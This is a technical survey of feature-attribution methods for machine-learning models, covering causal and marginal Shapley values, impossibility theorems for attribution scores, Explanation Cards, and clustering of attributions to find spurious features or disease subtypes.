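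The multiplication counts causal strength twice. Suppose the target is $X_2$ plus noise and the learned graph is $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$. The effects on the target are 0.8 and 1, so the method multiplies 0.4 and 0.6 by 0.44 and 0.56. After rescaling, the scores are about 0.35 and 0.65, although the model, the graph and the interventions are the same as before. The scores now also depend on the target, although they are meant to explain the model.

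Ng and colleagues simulated data in which smoking and stress both affect lung cancer risk and make people drink coffee. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0 because it gives zero to any feature with no path to the target in the learned graph, while Kernel SHAP gave coffee 1.95. The PC algorithm could find the direction of the arrows here because smoking and stress were independent causes with shared effects, which makes those effects colliders. If the trained model used coffee, as the 1.95 suggests, someone checking the model would not see this from Causal SHAP's score.

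On two medical datasets whose causal graphs are unknown, Ng and colleagues added features to the model in order of importance and measured its accuracy. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the next best method 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. These differences are much smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between runs with different random seeds. The test also measures only how well a ranking suits the model, so it cannot show whether the causal graph is right.

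Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, avoid building a graph at all. Their method explains the target and needs no prediction model. For each feature, it estimates

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)],$$

with features in standardised units, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the target. To train it, they simulated causal systems from 11 families, including some with curved effects and some with hidden confounders. They calculated the true effects in each system, then trained a neural network to predict them from a table of observations. Given a new table, the network estimates all the effects in one pass.

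The table shows the correlation between estimated and true effects in new simulated systems with five features.

| Type of system | FADO | LiNGAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Linear, other noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Polynomial effects | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

SHAP was at a disadvantage because it measures something else. FADO's lower scores occur in systems with normal noise or hidden confounders, as theory predicts. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the best possible network of this kind averages the effects over all causal systems that fit the data, weighted by how common each system is in training. Suppose the target is $X_2$ plus noise. Then $\Delta_1$ is 1.6 if $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and 0 if $X_2$ causes $X_1$. If both systems are equally common in training and no others fit, the estimate is 0.8,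 which is wrong in either case.

The test systems also came from the same families as the training systems. When Flaxman and colleagues used real features with simulated outcomes, they added a column calculated from the outcome, so its true effect was zero. FADO estimated average absolute effects between 0.35 and 1.12 for such columns, which were smaller than those given by simple correlation. In a real marketing experiment, it estimated an effect of 1.03 for a similar column and almost no effect for the e-mail that the experimenters had randomised. It did better on 124 randomised trials without added columns, where its estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.85.

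### How errors in the graph reach the scores

Reversing a single arrow can shift a large share of the credit. In the running example, it changes the causal Shapley value of $X_1$ from 0.4 to 0 and its asymmetric value from 0.8 to 0. Michiels and colleagues measured the effect of many errors at once by changing arrows among the genes that drive their simulated cells. Their method scored 97.8 with the correct graph. The table shows its score for each share of arrows changed.

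| Change to the graph | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

The same changes among background genes made almost no difference. False arrows probably did little harm because the variables they joined showed no dependence, so the surrogate learned slopes near zero. They could do harm if a hidden common cause made the variables correlated. If such a cause produced the correlation of 0.8 in the running example, a surrogate with a false arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ would learn a slope of 0.8, and $X_1$ would get a score of 0.8 instead of 0. An analyst who is unsure about an arrow therefore can't assume that including it is safe.

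When several graphs fit the data, the analyst can report a range for each feature. If either feature in the running example might cause the other, the causal Shapley value is between 0 and 0.4 for $X_1$ and between 0.6 and 1 for $X_2$. Allowing for a hidden common cause doesn't change these ranges. So the analyst can conclude that $X_2$ matters more than $X_1$, but not that $X_1$ matters at all.

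IDA returns one possible effect for each compatible graph, so its output can already be used to compute such ranges. But Causal SHAP uses the mean effect for each arrow, and Ng and colleagues leave combining the results of several graphs to future work. Flaxman and colleagues estimate FADO's uncertainty by running it on random resamples of the table. In their tests, the spread of the results tracked the size of the errors. With a very large table, however, every resample would give nearly the same average over the compatible systems, so the spread would be small even if the direction of an arrow remained unknown.

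### Credit for features that the model does not use

Even with the correct graph, $X_1$ gets a positive score when the model ignores it. Janzing and colleagues would object that changing the value of $X_1$ entered into the model can't change the output. An auditor could wrongly accuse a lender of using a feature that only affects one of the model's inputs. Causal SHAP can also lead to the opposite error, as the zero score for coffee shows.

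Michiels and colleagues accept that their scores are "true to the data rather than to the model" and should not be used to find a model's faults. The scores are for someone who wants to know what would follow from a change in the world. For example, if a patient eats less salt and her blood pressure falls, a model that predicts stroke risk from blood pressure alone will give her a lower risk. Eating less salt therefore lowers her predicted risk, even though salt intake is not an input to the model. To conclude that her real risk would fall too, we would also need the model to reflect how blood pressure affects strokes.

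Heskes and colleagues separate direct from indirect effects, which partly meets the needs of both readers. For $X_1$ in the running example, the auditor sees a direct effect of 0 and the patient sees an indirect effect of 0.4. The direct effect is 0 whichever way the arrow points, but the indirect effect of 0.4 is correct only if $X_1$ affects $X_2$.

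## The view that attribution scores say too little even about the model

An auditor who only wants to know how a program works can ignore the causal relations among patients' real features. But a positive score for one input, even an exact marginal Shapley value, doesn't show that raising that input would raise the output. The score is the input's share of the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, and it doesn't determine how the output changes near the patient's own values.

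### Opposite responses with the same score

Suppose a model predicts stroke risk from hours of sleep alone. A third of the population sleeps 6 hours, a third 7 and a third 8. The patient sleeps 7. Because sleep is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the output for the patient minus the average output for the population. The table shows four possible models, with outputs in percent.

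| How the output depends on sleep | 6 hours | 7 hours | 8 hours | Average | Score at 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | 2 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Falls throughout | 11 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Flat near 7 hours, lower at 6 and 8 | 6.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Flat up to 7.5 hours, then rises | 8 | 8 | 23 | 13 | −5 |

Someone who sees only a score of 1 can't tell whether a little more sleep would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The model with the score of −5 gives the same output for any amount of sleep close to 7 hours.

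The same trick works for any local behaviour. Let $g$ be the behaviour we want within a distance $\delta$ of $x$, and suppose that some of the data lie above $x + \delta$. Let $f$ equal $g$ near $x$, stay constant below that range, and continue above it along the line

$$f(t) = g(x+\delta) + \beta\,(t - x - \delta).$$

The average output is then $C + \beta m$, where $C$ does not depend on $\beta$ and $m = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, X - x - \delta)]$ is positive. We can give the average, and therefore the score, any value by changing the slope $\beta$, without changing $f$ near $x$. If the outputs are probabilities, they must stay between 0 and 1, which limits the possible scores, but the table shows that the problem remains.

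### A test that cannot beat guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this idea into a theorem about hypothesis tests. A user wants to decide between two claims about how the output responds to one feature near an example, such as "it rises" and "it falls". She sees only the attribution scores, and uses some rule $h$ to convert them into a probability of rejecting the first claim. Two numbers describe how well the rule works:

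- Specificity is the lowest probability that she keeps the first claim, among all models for which it is true.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability that she rejects the first claim, among all models for which the second is true.

Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1, so guessing produces a sum of 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the scores can do better:

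$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

It has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
- The baseline data include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question. One training example is enough.
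- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave as either claim requires near the example and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with the common ReLU units meet this condition.

The proof uses two models with the same scores, one rising and one falling, built as above. Linearity extends the construction to many features. Because the scores match, the rule rejects the first claim with the same probability $p$ for both models. Its specificity is therefore at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$.

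The theorem doesn't make the scores false, but people often want to know more than whether a model uses a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of survival. The theorem assumes continuous features, so it doesn't directly cover on-or-off criteria, but inferring no effect from a value near zero can fail for them too. Suppose either of two criteria alone raises a payoff from 0 to 1, while both together leave it at 0. Each has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(0-1) = 0$, although adding or removing either one always changes the payoff.

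### Simple models and tiny changes

The theorem concerns the worst case, because specificity and sensitivity are minimums over all models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average error for a simple family of functions, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If $n = 2$, $x = 1$, and the baseline data have mean 0 and variance 0.75, the score is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. But the error comes from treating the sign of the score as the sign of the slope, since anyone who knows that the model belongs to this family can calculate $a$ from the score and then find the exact slope.

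Linear models are another exception. A user who knows how far a feature's value is from its average can work out the feature's coefficient from its marginal Shapley value, unless the value is exactly average.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient can detect with perfect specificity and sensitivity whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided that the neighbourhood is small enough. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients don't improve as the neighbourhood shrinks. The rising, falling and flat sleep models all keep a score of 1, however small the change.

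### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on models trained on five tabular datasets, on topics such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image datasets. They trained ten small neural networks on each dataset and computed attribution scores for 20 test examples per network. They then tested whether the scores could predict if raising or lowering a feature would give a higher output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and ran the network again.

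SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, as one would expect for questions about small changes, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually look at whole regions. The networks were also small by today's standards, so the results show that the failure occurs in trained models but not how common it is in current ones.

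Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct method, which is to run the model on changed inputs and look at the results. Suppose that the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. If it changes by $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a range of length $\delta$, it must also differ from its original value over a stretch about $2\varepsilon/L$ long. The chance that $n$ random queries all miss this stretch is about

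$$\left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five queries are enough to find the effect about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. The user also needs access to the model, which a rejected loan applicant usually doesn't have.

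### Shapley values as measures of importance

People use Shapley values both to predict how a model will respond and to rank features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the values suit neither purpose in general. To show how prediction can fail, they give the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2 and the average output is 0, so the score is +2. She might take the positive score as a reason to increase $x$, but that would lower the output, which is highest at $x = 1$.

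For ranking, their example is a product of independent features with mean zero. The expected product is zero until every feature is known, so all the credit comes from adding the last feature, and every feature gets an equal share. With $f = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1, 10)$, both features score 5. Equal scores are reasonable for describing what happens when one feature returns to its average, because the output drops to zero either way. But raising $x_1$ by one unit adds 10 to the output, while raising $x_2$ by the same amount adds only 1.

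Conditional Shapley values also depend on which features the analyst lists. In the two-coin example, each coin has a score of ¼ when the output is 1. If the analyst adds a third feature that always equals the second coin, the first coin's score rises to ⅓, while the second coin and its copy get 1/12 each, by the formulas Kumar and colleagues derive for this case. The first coin now seems more important than the second and its copy together, although no prediction has changed.

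Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge Shapley values by a logical definition of relevance. Fixing the values of some sets of features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is irreducible if no smaller part of it gives the same guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one.

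Two independent fair coins are enough to produce this reversal. Let the output be 1 whenever the first coin shows heads. If the first coin shows tails, the output is 0 when the second shows heads and 4 when it shows tails. Now explain the case where both show heads. The first coin guarantees the output of 1 by itself, so the second is irrelevant. The average output is 1.5, the expected output is 1 if only the first coin is known and 0.5 if only the second is known, and the output is 1 if both are known. The scores are therefore

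$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 1.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5 - 1.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = -0.5 .$$

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that such errors arise because Shapley values average over sets of features that should not count. In this example, the second coin gets its score from the set in which the first coin is unknown. A defender of Shapley values could reply that the second coin landing heads did rule out an output of 4, which helps explain why the prediction is below average. That is a fair answer to a question about the average, but it doesn't show which feature guarantees the prediction.

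*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. It does not establish which kinds of function have this problem, so it does not show how often a ranking would mislead someone in practice.

### When an explanation is informative

The example of $f(x) = ax^n - x$ showed that a score can reveal everything to a user who already knows enough about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, built a definition around this prior knowledge. Suppose the user knows that $f$ belongs to a class $\mathcal F$ of functions. The prediction $f(x_0)$ and then the explanation $E(f, x_0)$ narrow down the possibilities:

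$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}.$$

The explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$. Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i),$$

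where the points $x_i$ come from the data distribution and each label $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An informative explanation must therefore do more than exclude a few functions. It must make the remaining ones less flexible as a group.

A gradient is informative if the user knows that the model is linear, because the prediction and the slope together determine the function, but not if she knows only that the model is differentiable. Whatever function best fits the random labels, one can give it the required gradient at $x_0$ by bending it in a tiny region around that point, without changing its values at the sampled points. This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' result for gradients, because that result concerned changes small enough for the slope to remain accurate, while Günther and colleagues ask what the user learns about the rest of the function.

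They also prove that SHAP values are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. They conclude that local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. This goes too far, because an exact non-zero marginal score for gender proves that a hiring program uses that entry for some inputs. That finding could decide an audit, even though the definition needn't count it as information, since the functions consistent with the score may still fit random labels equally well.

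### Explanation Cards

Providers can supply some of the missing information with the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation that states which conclusions the explanation supports.

Their SHAP card is based mathematically on local stability. SHAP values are locally stable in a region $U$ around $x_0$ if $|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x_0)| \le \varepsilon_j$ for every feature $j$ and every $x$ in $U$. Because the scores sum to the output minus the average output, the output anywhere in $U$ differs from the output at $x_0$ by at most the sum of the tolerances $\varepsilon_j$. For example, if the output at $x_0$ is 0.7 and the tolerances sum to 0.1, every patient in the region has an output between 0.6 and 0.8.

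Günther and colleagues prove that stable SHAP values are informative if the tolerances are small enough, even when the user knows only that the model is continuous or a decision tree. But this standard is easy to meet. With an output of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, a total tolerance of 0.6 is small enough, although it guarantees only that similar patients get an output of at least 0.1.

Stability also doesn't show how the output responds to a single feature. In one of their examples, from a model of heart disease, older patients within a group of similar people have higher SHAP values for age. Yet increasing only the age of one of these patients lowers the output for her, because age interacts with other features and changes their scores too. To expose such cases, the provider prepares the card as follows.

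1. It finds the 50 patients most similar to the one being explained and reports the range of each feature among them, such as ages 29 to 62.
2. For each feature, it plots the patients' SHAP values against the feature and fits a curve.
3. It varies that feature across the reported range for each patient, keeps the others fixed and runs the model again.
4. It shifts each resulting curve to pass through that patient's SHAP value, then draws dotted lines at the highest and lowest points of all the curves.

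A doctor can use the fitted curve as an approximate guide to how age affects the prediction for these patients if the dotted lines are close together. The card includes a warning against this use when the lines are far apart. The curve can be exact for an additive model, where each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature.

The card is clearly better than a bare score, but its most useful part comes from the third step, the direct querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A doctor could look at those curves without any SHAP values. The dotted lines cover only the 50 patients, not everyone whose features fall within the same ranges. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

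### What a causal graph would leave unsolved

Knowing the causal graph may help an analyst divide credit between a feature and its copy, but it doesn't fix the other failures. The sleep model has only one feature, so the marginal, conditional and causal rules all give the same score. In the example where one coin guarantees the output, the coins are independent and neither causes the other, so all three rules again give scores of 0 and −0.5. The impossibility theorem also applies to causal Shapley values whenever no feature causes another, because they then equal marginal Shapley values.

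Causal knowledge of the world also cannot replace information about the model. Günther and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that estimates the causal relations around a patient and returns one variable as the explanation. The algorithm would return the same variable for every model, so its answer gives no information about the model that made the prediction.

The difficulty remains even if the analyst explains the target instead of the model. Suppose the first three rows of the sleep table show people's real stroke risks in three worlds, and nothing confounds sleep and strokes. Seven hours of sleep has a do-Shapley value of 1 in every world, but sleeping a little longer would raise the risk in the first, lower it in the second and make no difference in the third. All three worlds have the same causal graph, with one arrow from sleep to stroke, because a graph shows which variables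 affect which but not whether an effect is positive or negative.

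## Clustering attributions across many examples

One person's score for sleep couldn't show whether the predicted stroke risk rises or falls with more sleep, but several people's scores can. People who sleep 6, 7 and 8 hours get scores of −5, 1 and 4 from the model whose output rises with sleep, and 4, 1 and −5 from the model whose output falls. Plotting the scores against hours of sleep is enough to tell the two models apart. The pattern is this clear because sleep is the only feature. When features interact, people with the same amount of sleep can get different scores, and a model with hundreds of features needs hundreds of plots. Developers therefore summarise the scores by averaging them or by sorting the examples into groups.

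### Averages of absolute scores

The usual summary is the mean of each feature's absolute scores over the training data. For both sleep models this mean is $(5+1+4)/3 \approx 3.3$, so the summary loses the direction again. It also hides how a feature's influence is spread across people, since a feature that scores 10 for one person in ten and 0 for the rest has the same average as one that scores 1 for everybody.

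*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a feature's rank can depend on the summary statistic. In a model trained on American census data to predict whether a person earned at least \$50,000, capital gain, the profit from selling assets such as shares, ranked third by mean absolute score but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean (0.43 against 0.73) but were in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range (the highest score minus the lowest), because a few people had extreme losses.

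The range of a feature's attributions can depend on a single person, so Okeson and colleagues also measured the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. In a model that uses health survey data to predict the risk of death, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count ranked highly on the percentile measure. This suggests that the white cell count matters for a larger group of people.

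All ten developers interviewed used the standard ranking in their work, although some knew its faults. Seven then examined a model, first with the standard ranking and then with all four. The extra rankings made them less confident that they understood the model and gave them ideas for debugging it. One noticed patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was probably a data error. Several worried about the time such comparisons take. Everyone saw the rankings in the same order and the group was small, so the study shows that extra rankings prompt useful questions but not that they lead to better models.

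Summaries of single features also can't show which scores occur together. If salt and sleep each have high scores for half the patients, their average scores are the same whether it is the same half or opposite halves. Clustering keeps this information by treating each patient's scores as one point, called an attribution vector, and grouping nearby points.

### Clustering by rank

In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) group examples whose attributions rank the features similarly. Their method, Global Attribution Mapping, has four steps.

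1. It takes the absolute value of each score and divides it by the total for that example. Scores of 4 for salt and −1 for sleep become shares of 0.8 and 0.2.
2. It computes a distance between every two examples. In one version, each pair of features that the two examples rank in opposite orders adds $w_i w_j$ to the distance, where $w_i$ is the product of feature $i$'s shares in the two examples.
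3. It picks $K$ examples at random as centres, or medoids, and assigns every example to the nearest one. In each group, the member with the smallest total distance to the others becomes the new medoid. The algorithm repeats this until the groups settle.
4. It reports each medoid's shares as the explanation for its group, along with the size of the group.

The user chooses the number of clusters, $K$, often using the silhouette score, which compares how close each example is to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster.

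The first step discards the signs of the attributions, so a patient whose salt intake raises her predicted risk can end up in the same group as one whose salt intake lowers it. The distance formula can also place examples with opposite shares closer together than examples with nearly the same shares. It puts (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) only 0.0001 apart, but (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) 0.062 apart. A version based on squared differences in rank has the same problem when there are two features.

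Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two groups. Feature A determined the class in one group and feature B in the other. The method used LIME scores for a neural network to divide 2,000 examples into groups of 953 and 1,047. Feature A had 93% of the importance in one group's medoid and feature B had 95% in the other's, which matches the design. But both features lay between 0 and 2 in the first simulated group and between 3 and 5 in the second, so clustering the raw data would have found the groups just as easily.

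The method also grouped 1,000 mushrooms by their attributions from a network that predicts which ones are poisonous. It found three groups with each of three attribution methods. The leading features overlapped, but their order and the group sizes depended on the attribution method.

### The copyright tag

Clustering has been more useful for finding faults in image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, which groups heatmaps of pixel scores.

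1. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation computes a heatmap for each image. It starts with the model's output and works back through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.
2. The program shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. It links similar heatmaps and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links.
4. It looks for a large gap between successive eigenvalues. If the heatmaps formed four completely unconnected groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. A jump after the fourth therefore suggests four well-separated groups.

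A person then inspects the few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, which contains 9,963 photographs. The pictures of horses formed four groups. In one, the classifier focused on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it focused on a copyright tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

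The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so the clusters confirmed a suspicion, which they then tested by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained for the same task.

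For that network, clustering revealed a problem that manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had missed. The heatmaps for aeroplanes fell into very distinct groups, and those in one group highlighted the padding that the researchers had added to make the photographs square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. When the researchers then changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

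In both cases, the proof came from editing the images. A heatmap cluster suggests that a classifier relies on a tag or on padding, and changing only that part of the image shows whether it does. This test doesn't require a causal graph of the world because it intervenes on the model's input.

Spectral relevance analysis works less well as an automatic labelling tool. Several methods for correcting a model's reliance on a misleading feature need to know which images contain that feature. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used the clusters to supply these labels, deliberately choosing small datasets in which the misleading feature almost always went with one class. Clustering worked poorly for complex features and for very small groups of exceptions, which are the images a correction method needs most. The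 most consistently successful correction method in their comparison did not require group labels.

### Clusters as disease subtypes

Doctors want to divide patients with the same diagnosis into groups with different underlying diseases. Clustering their raw measurements often separates them by age or sex instead. *Clusters in Explanation Space* (Schulz, Verma and colleagues, 2019) proposes training a classifier to recognise the disease, then clustering patients by its SHAP values. Measurements that don't help the diagnosis get SHAP values near zero, so they have little effect on the clusters.

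To test this, they took data with known classes and merged several classes into one, as if they were undiscovered subtypes of a disease. They trained a random forest to distinguish the merged class from the rest, without using the original labels. They then clustered the examples and measured how well the clusters matched the hidden classes, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

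| Data | Clusters of raw features | Clusters of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Brain scans, by age group | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Gene activity in cancers | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The gain was large except for the brain scans. But each test contained real hidden classes, so the results don't show how often the method would find subtypes when there are none. It could also miss real subtypes, because two subtypes that differ from healthy people in the same measurements will have similar SHAP values even if the subtypes need different treatments.

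Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, simulated data in which examples could reach the same class by two routes. They drew 1,500 examples with ten features, each distributed uniformly between −5 and 5. Examples usually belonged to the first class if the first two features were both positive, to the second if both were negative, and to the third if their signs differed. The two routes to the third class were a positive first feature with a negative second one, and the reverse. A map of the raw data showed no groups, but the SHAP values of a tree-based model formed four clusters, one for each of the first two classes and one for each route to the third.

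These clusters reflect the classification rule, not the population, because the simulated features are evenly spread and the examples form no natural groups. When Lin and Fukuyama used a finer setting, one of the four clusters split in two according to a feature with only a minor effect. They took this as a sign that the method is sensitive without losing the main pattern. The split also shows that the number of clusters depends on the analyst's settings.

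Whether attributions form clusters can also depend on the type of model. Suppose a group of patients has no subtypes. Their ages are evenly spread, and their stroke risk rises steadily from 0% at age 40 to 20% at age 80. A decision tree with one leaf per decade predicts 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and 17.5%, so every patient's score for age is −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 or 7.5, and the scores form four clusters. A linear model of the same patients gives scores spread evenly from −10 to 10, with no clusters.

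In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) found a similar pattern in real data. All three of their models, a decision tree, an ensemble of trees and a neural network, recovered the four groups in the simulation. On data from an Alzheimer's study, their SHAP values clustered differently, although their accuracies were all between 91% and 93%. The decision tree's SHAP values clustered by leaf, while the ensemble's formed many subgroups within each diagnosis. The neural network's SHAP values formed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease, with a separate cluster of healthy people. Part of the difference may arise because the network could use only the 737 patients, out of 2,422, who had complete records.

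The ensemble's clusters included two groups of patients with Alzheimer's disease. One cognitive test contributed more to the predictions in the first group, and a clinical dementia rating contributed more in the second. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that treatments aimed at the abilities each test measures might work better in the corresponding group. They did not test this, and the attribution scores give little reason to expect it. Both tests measure symptoms, so a high attribution score shows which symptoms helped the model recognise the disease, not what caused them.

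### Explaining a region instead of a person

SHAP values may themselves be poor material for clustering. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study models that use different features in different regions. Their simplest example has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0,\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0. \end{cases}$$

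When $x_6$ is negative, small changes to $x_3$ and $x_4$ don't affect the output, so both features are functionally null in that region. They still get nonzero Shapley values. In half of the orders in which features can be added, $x_3$ comes before $x_6$, when the model has an even chance of using $x_3$. Its score is therefore $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 x_3 = \tfrac14 x_3$. By the same reasoning, $x_1$ gets $\tfrac34 x_1$.

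In an example with $x_1 = x_2 = 0.2$, $x_3 = x_4 = 0.8$ and $x_6 = -0.5$, the output is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. The two features that produce it score 0.15 each, while the two inactive ones score 0.2 each. Feature $x_6$ scores −0.3, which brings the total to 0.4.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that are linear within each of several box-shaped regions, assuming independent features. A feature's Shapley value can depend on its coefficients in regions that don't contain the example, though a feature the model never uses still scores zero. The scores still fairly explain how the output differs from the average, since that average includes those other regions, but they don't show what the model does with similar examples.

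Their alternative, R-LOCO, is short for regional leave-out-covariates and works as follows.

1. The analyst trains a model $f_0$ on all the features and, for each feature $j$, another model $f_{-j}$ without it.
2. For each example, the program computes how much the squared error grows when the feature is missing:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{\bigl(Y - f_{-j}(X)\bigr)^2 - \bigl(Y - f_0(X)\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

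where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $Y$. To explain an existing model, the analyst puts the model's outputs in place of $Y$.

3. A clustering algorithm groups examples with similar vectors $(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_p)$.
4. The average vector in each cluster becomes the explanation for all its members.
5. A new example joins the cluster whose members have the most similar feature values. The published formula compares total distances, which would favour small clusters, so an average distance would be safer.

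In the example above, with exact calculations and before dividing by $\sigma^2$, the vector is $(0.04, 0.04, 0, 0, 0, 0.36)$, so the inactive features get zero even without clustering. Clustering helps detect dependences that an individual score can miss. If $x_1$ is 0, its average value, then leaving it out changes nothing and $\Delta_1$ is zero, even though the model uses $x_1$ throughout the region. Averaged over all examples with $x_6 \le 0$, $\Delta_1$ is $\tfrac13$.

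Amoukou and Brunel prove that R-LOCO scores depend only on the active region's coefficients if each cluster lies entirely inside one true region. If a cluster includes examples from other regions, the error grows with their share. The proof covers only features that don't define the boundaries between regions, so it excludes $x_6$.

The method was tested on three simulated models with independent features. The second model adds curved effects, and the third adds products of features. The score for each example was the number of highest-ranked features that were really active, ignoring switches such as $x_6$.

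| Method | Simplest model | Curved effects | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions supplied | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO with clusters of raw inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Leave-one-out scores without clusters | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The third row shows that clustering by importance helps, but very little in the model with interactions. The main difficulty in that model is finding the right regions, since R-LOCO reached 94% when it had them.

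SHAP's score of 41% on the simplest model is hard to explain. Active features have a weight of $\tfrac34$ and inactive ones only $\tfrac14$, so exact Shapley values should put active features in about 80% of the top two places. They should at least beat the 50% expected from a method that doesn't use the regions. The theorem still holds, but R-LOCO's real advantage over SHAP is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

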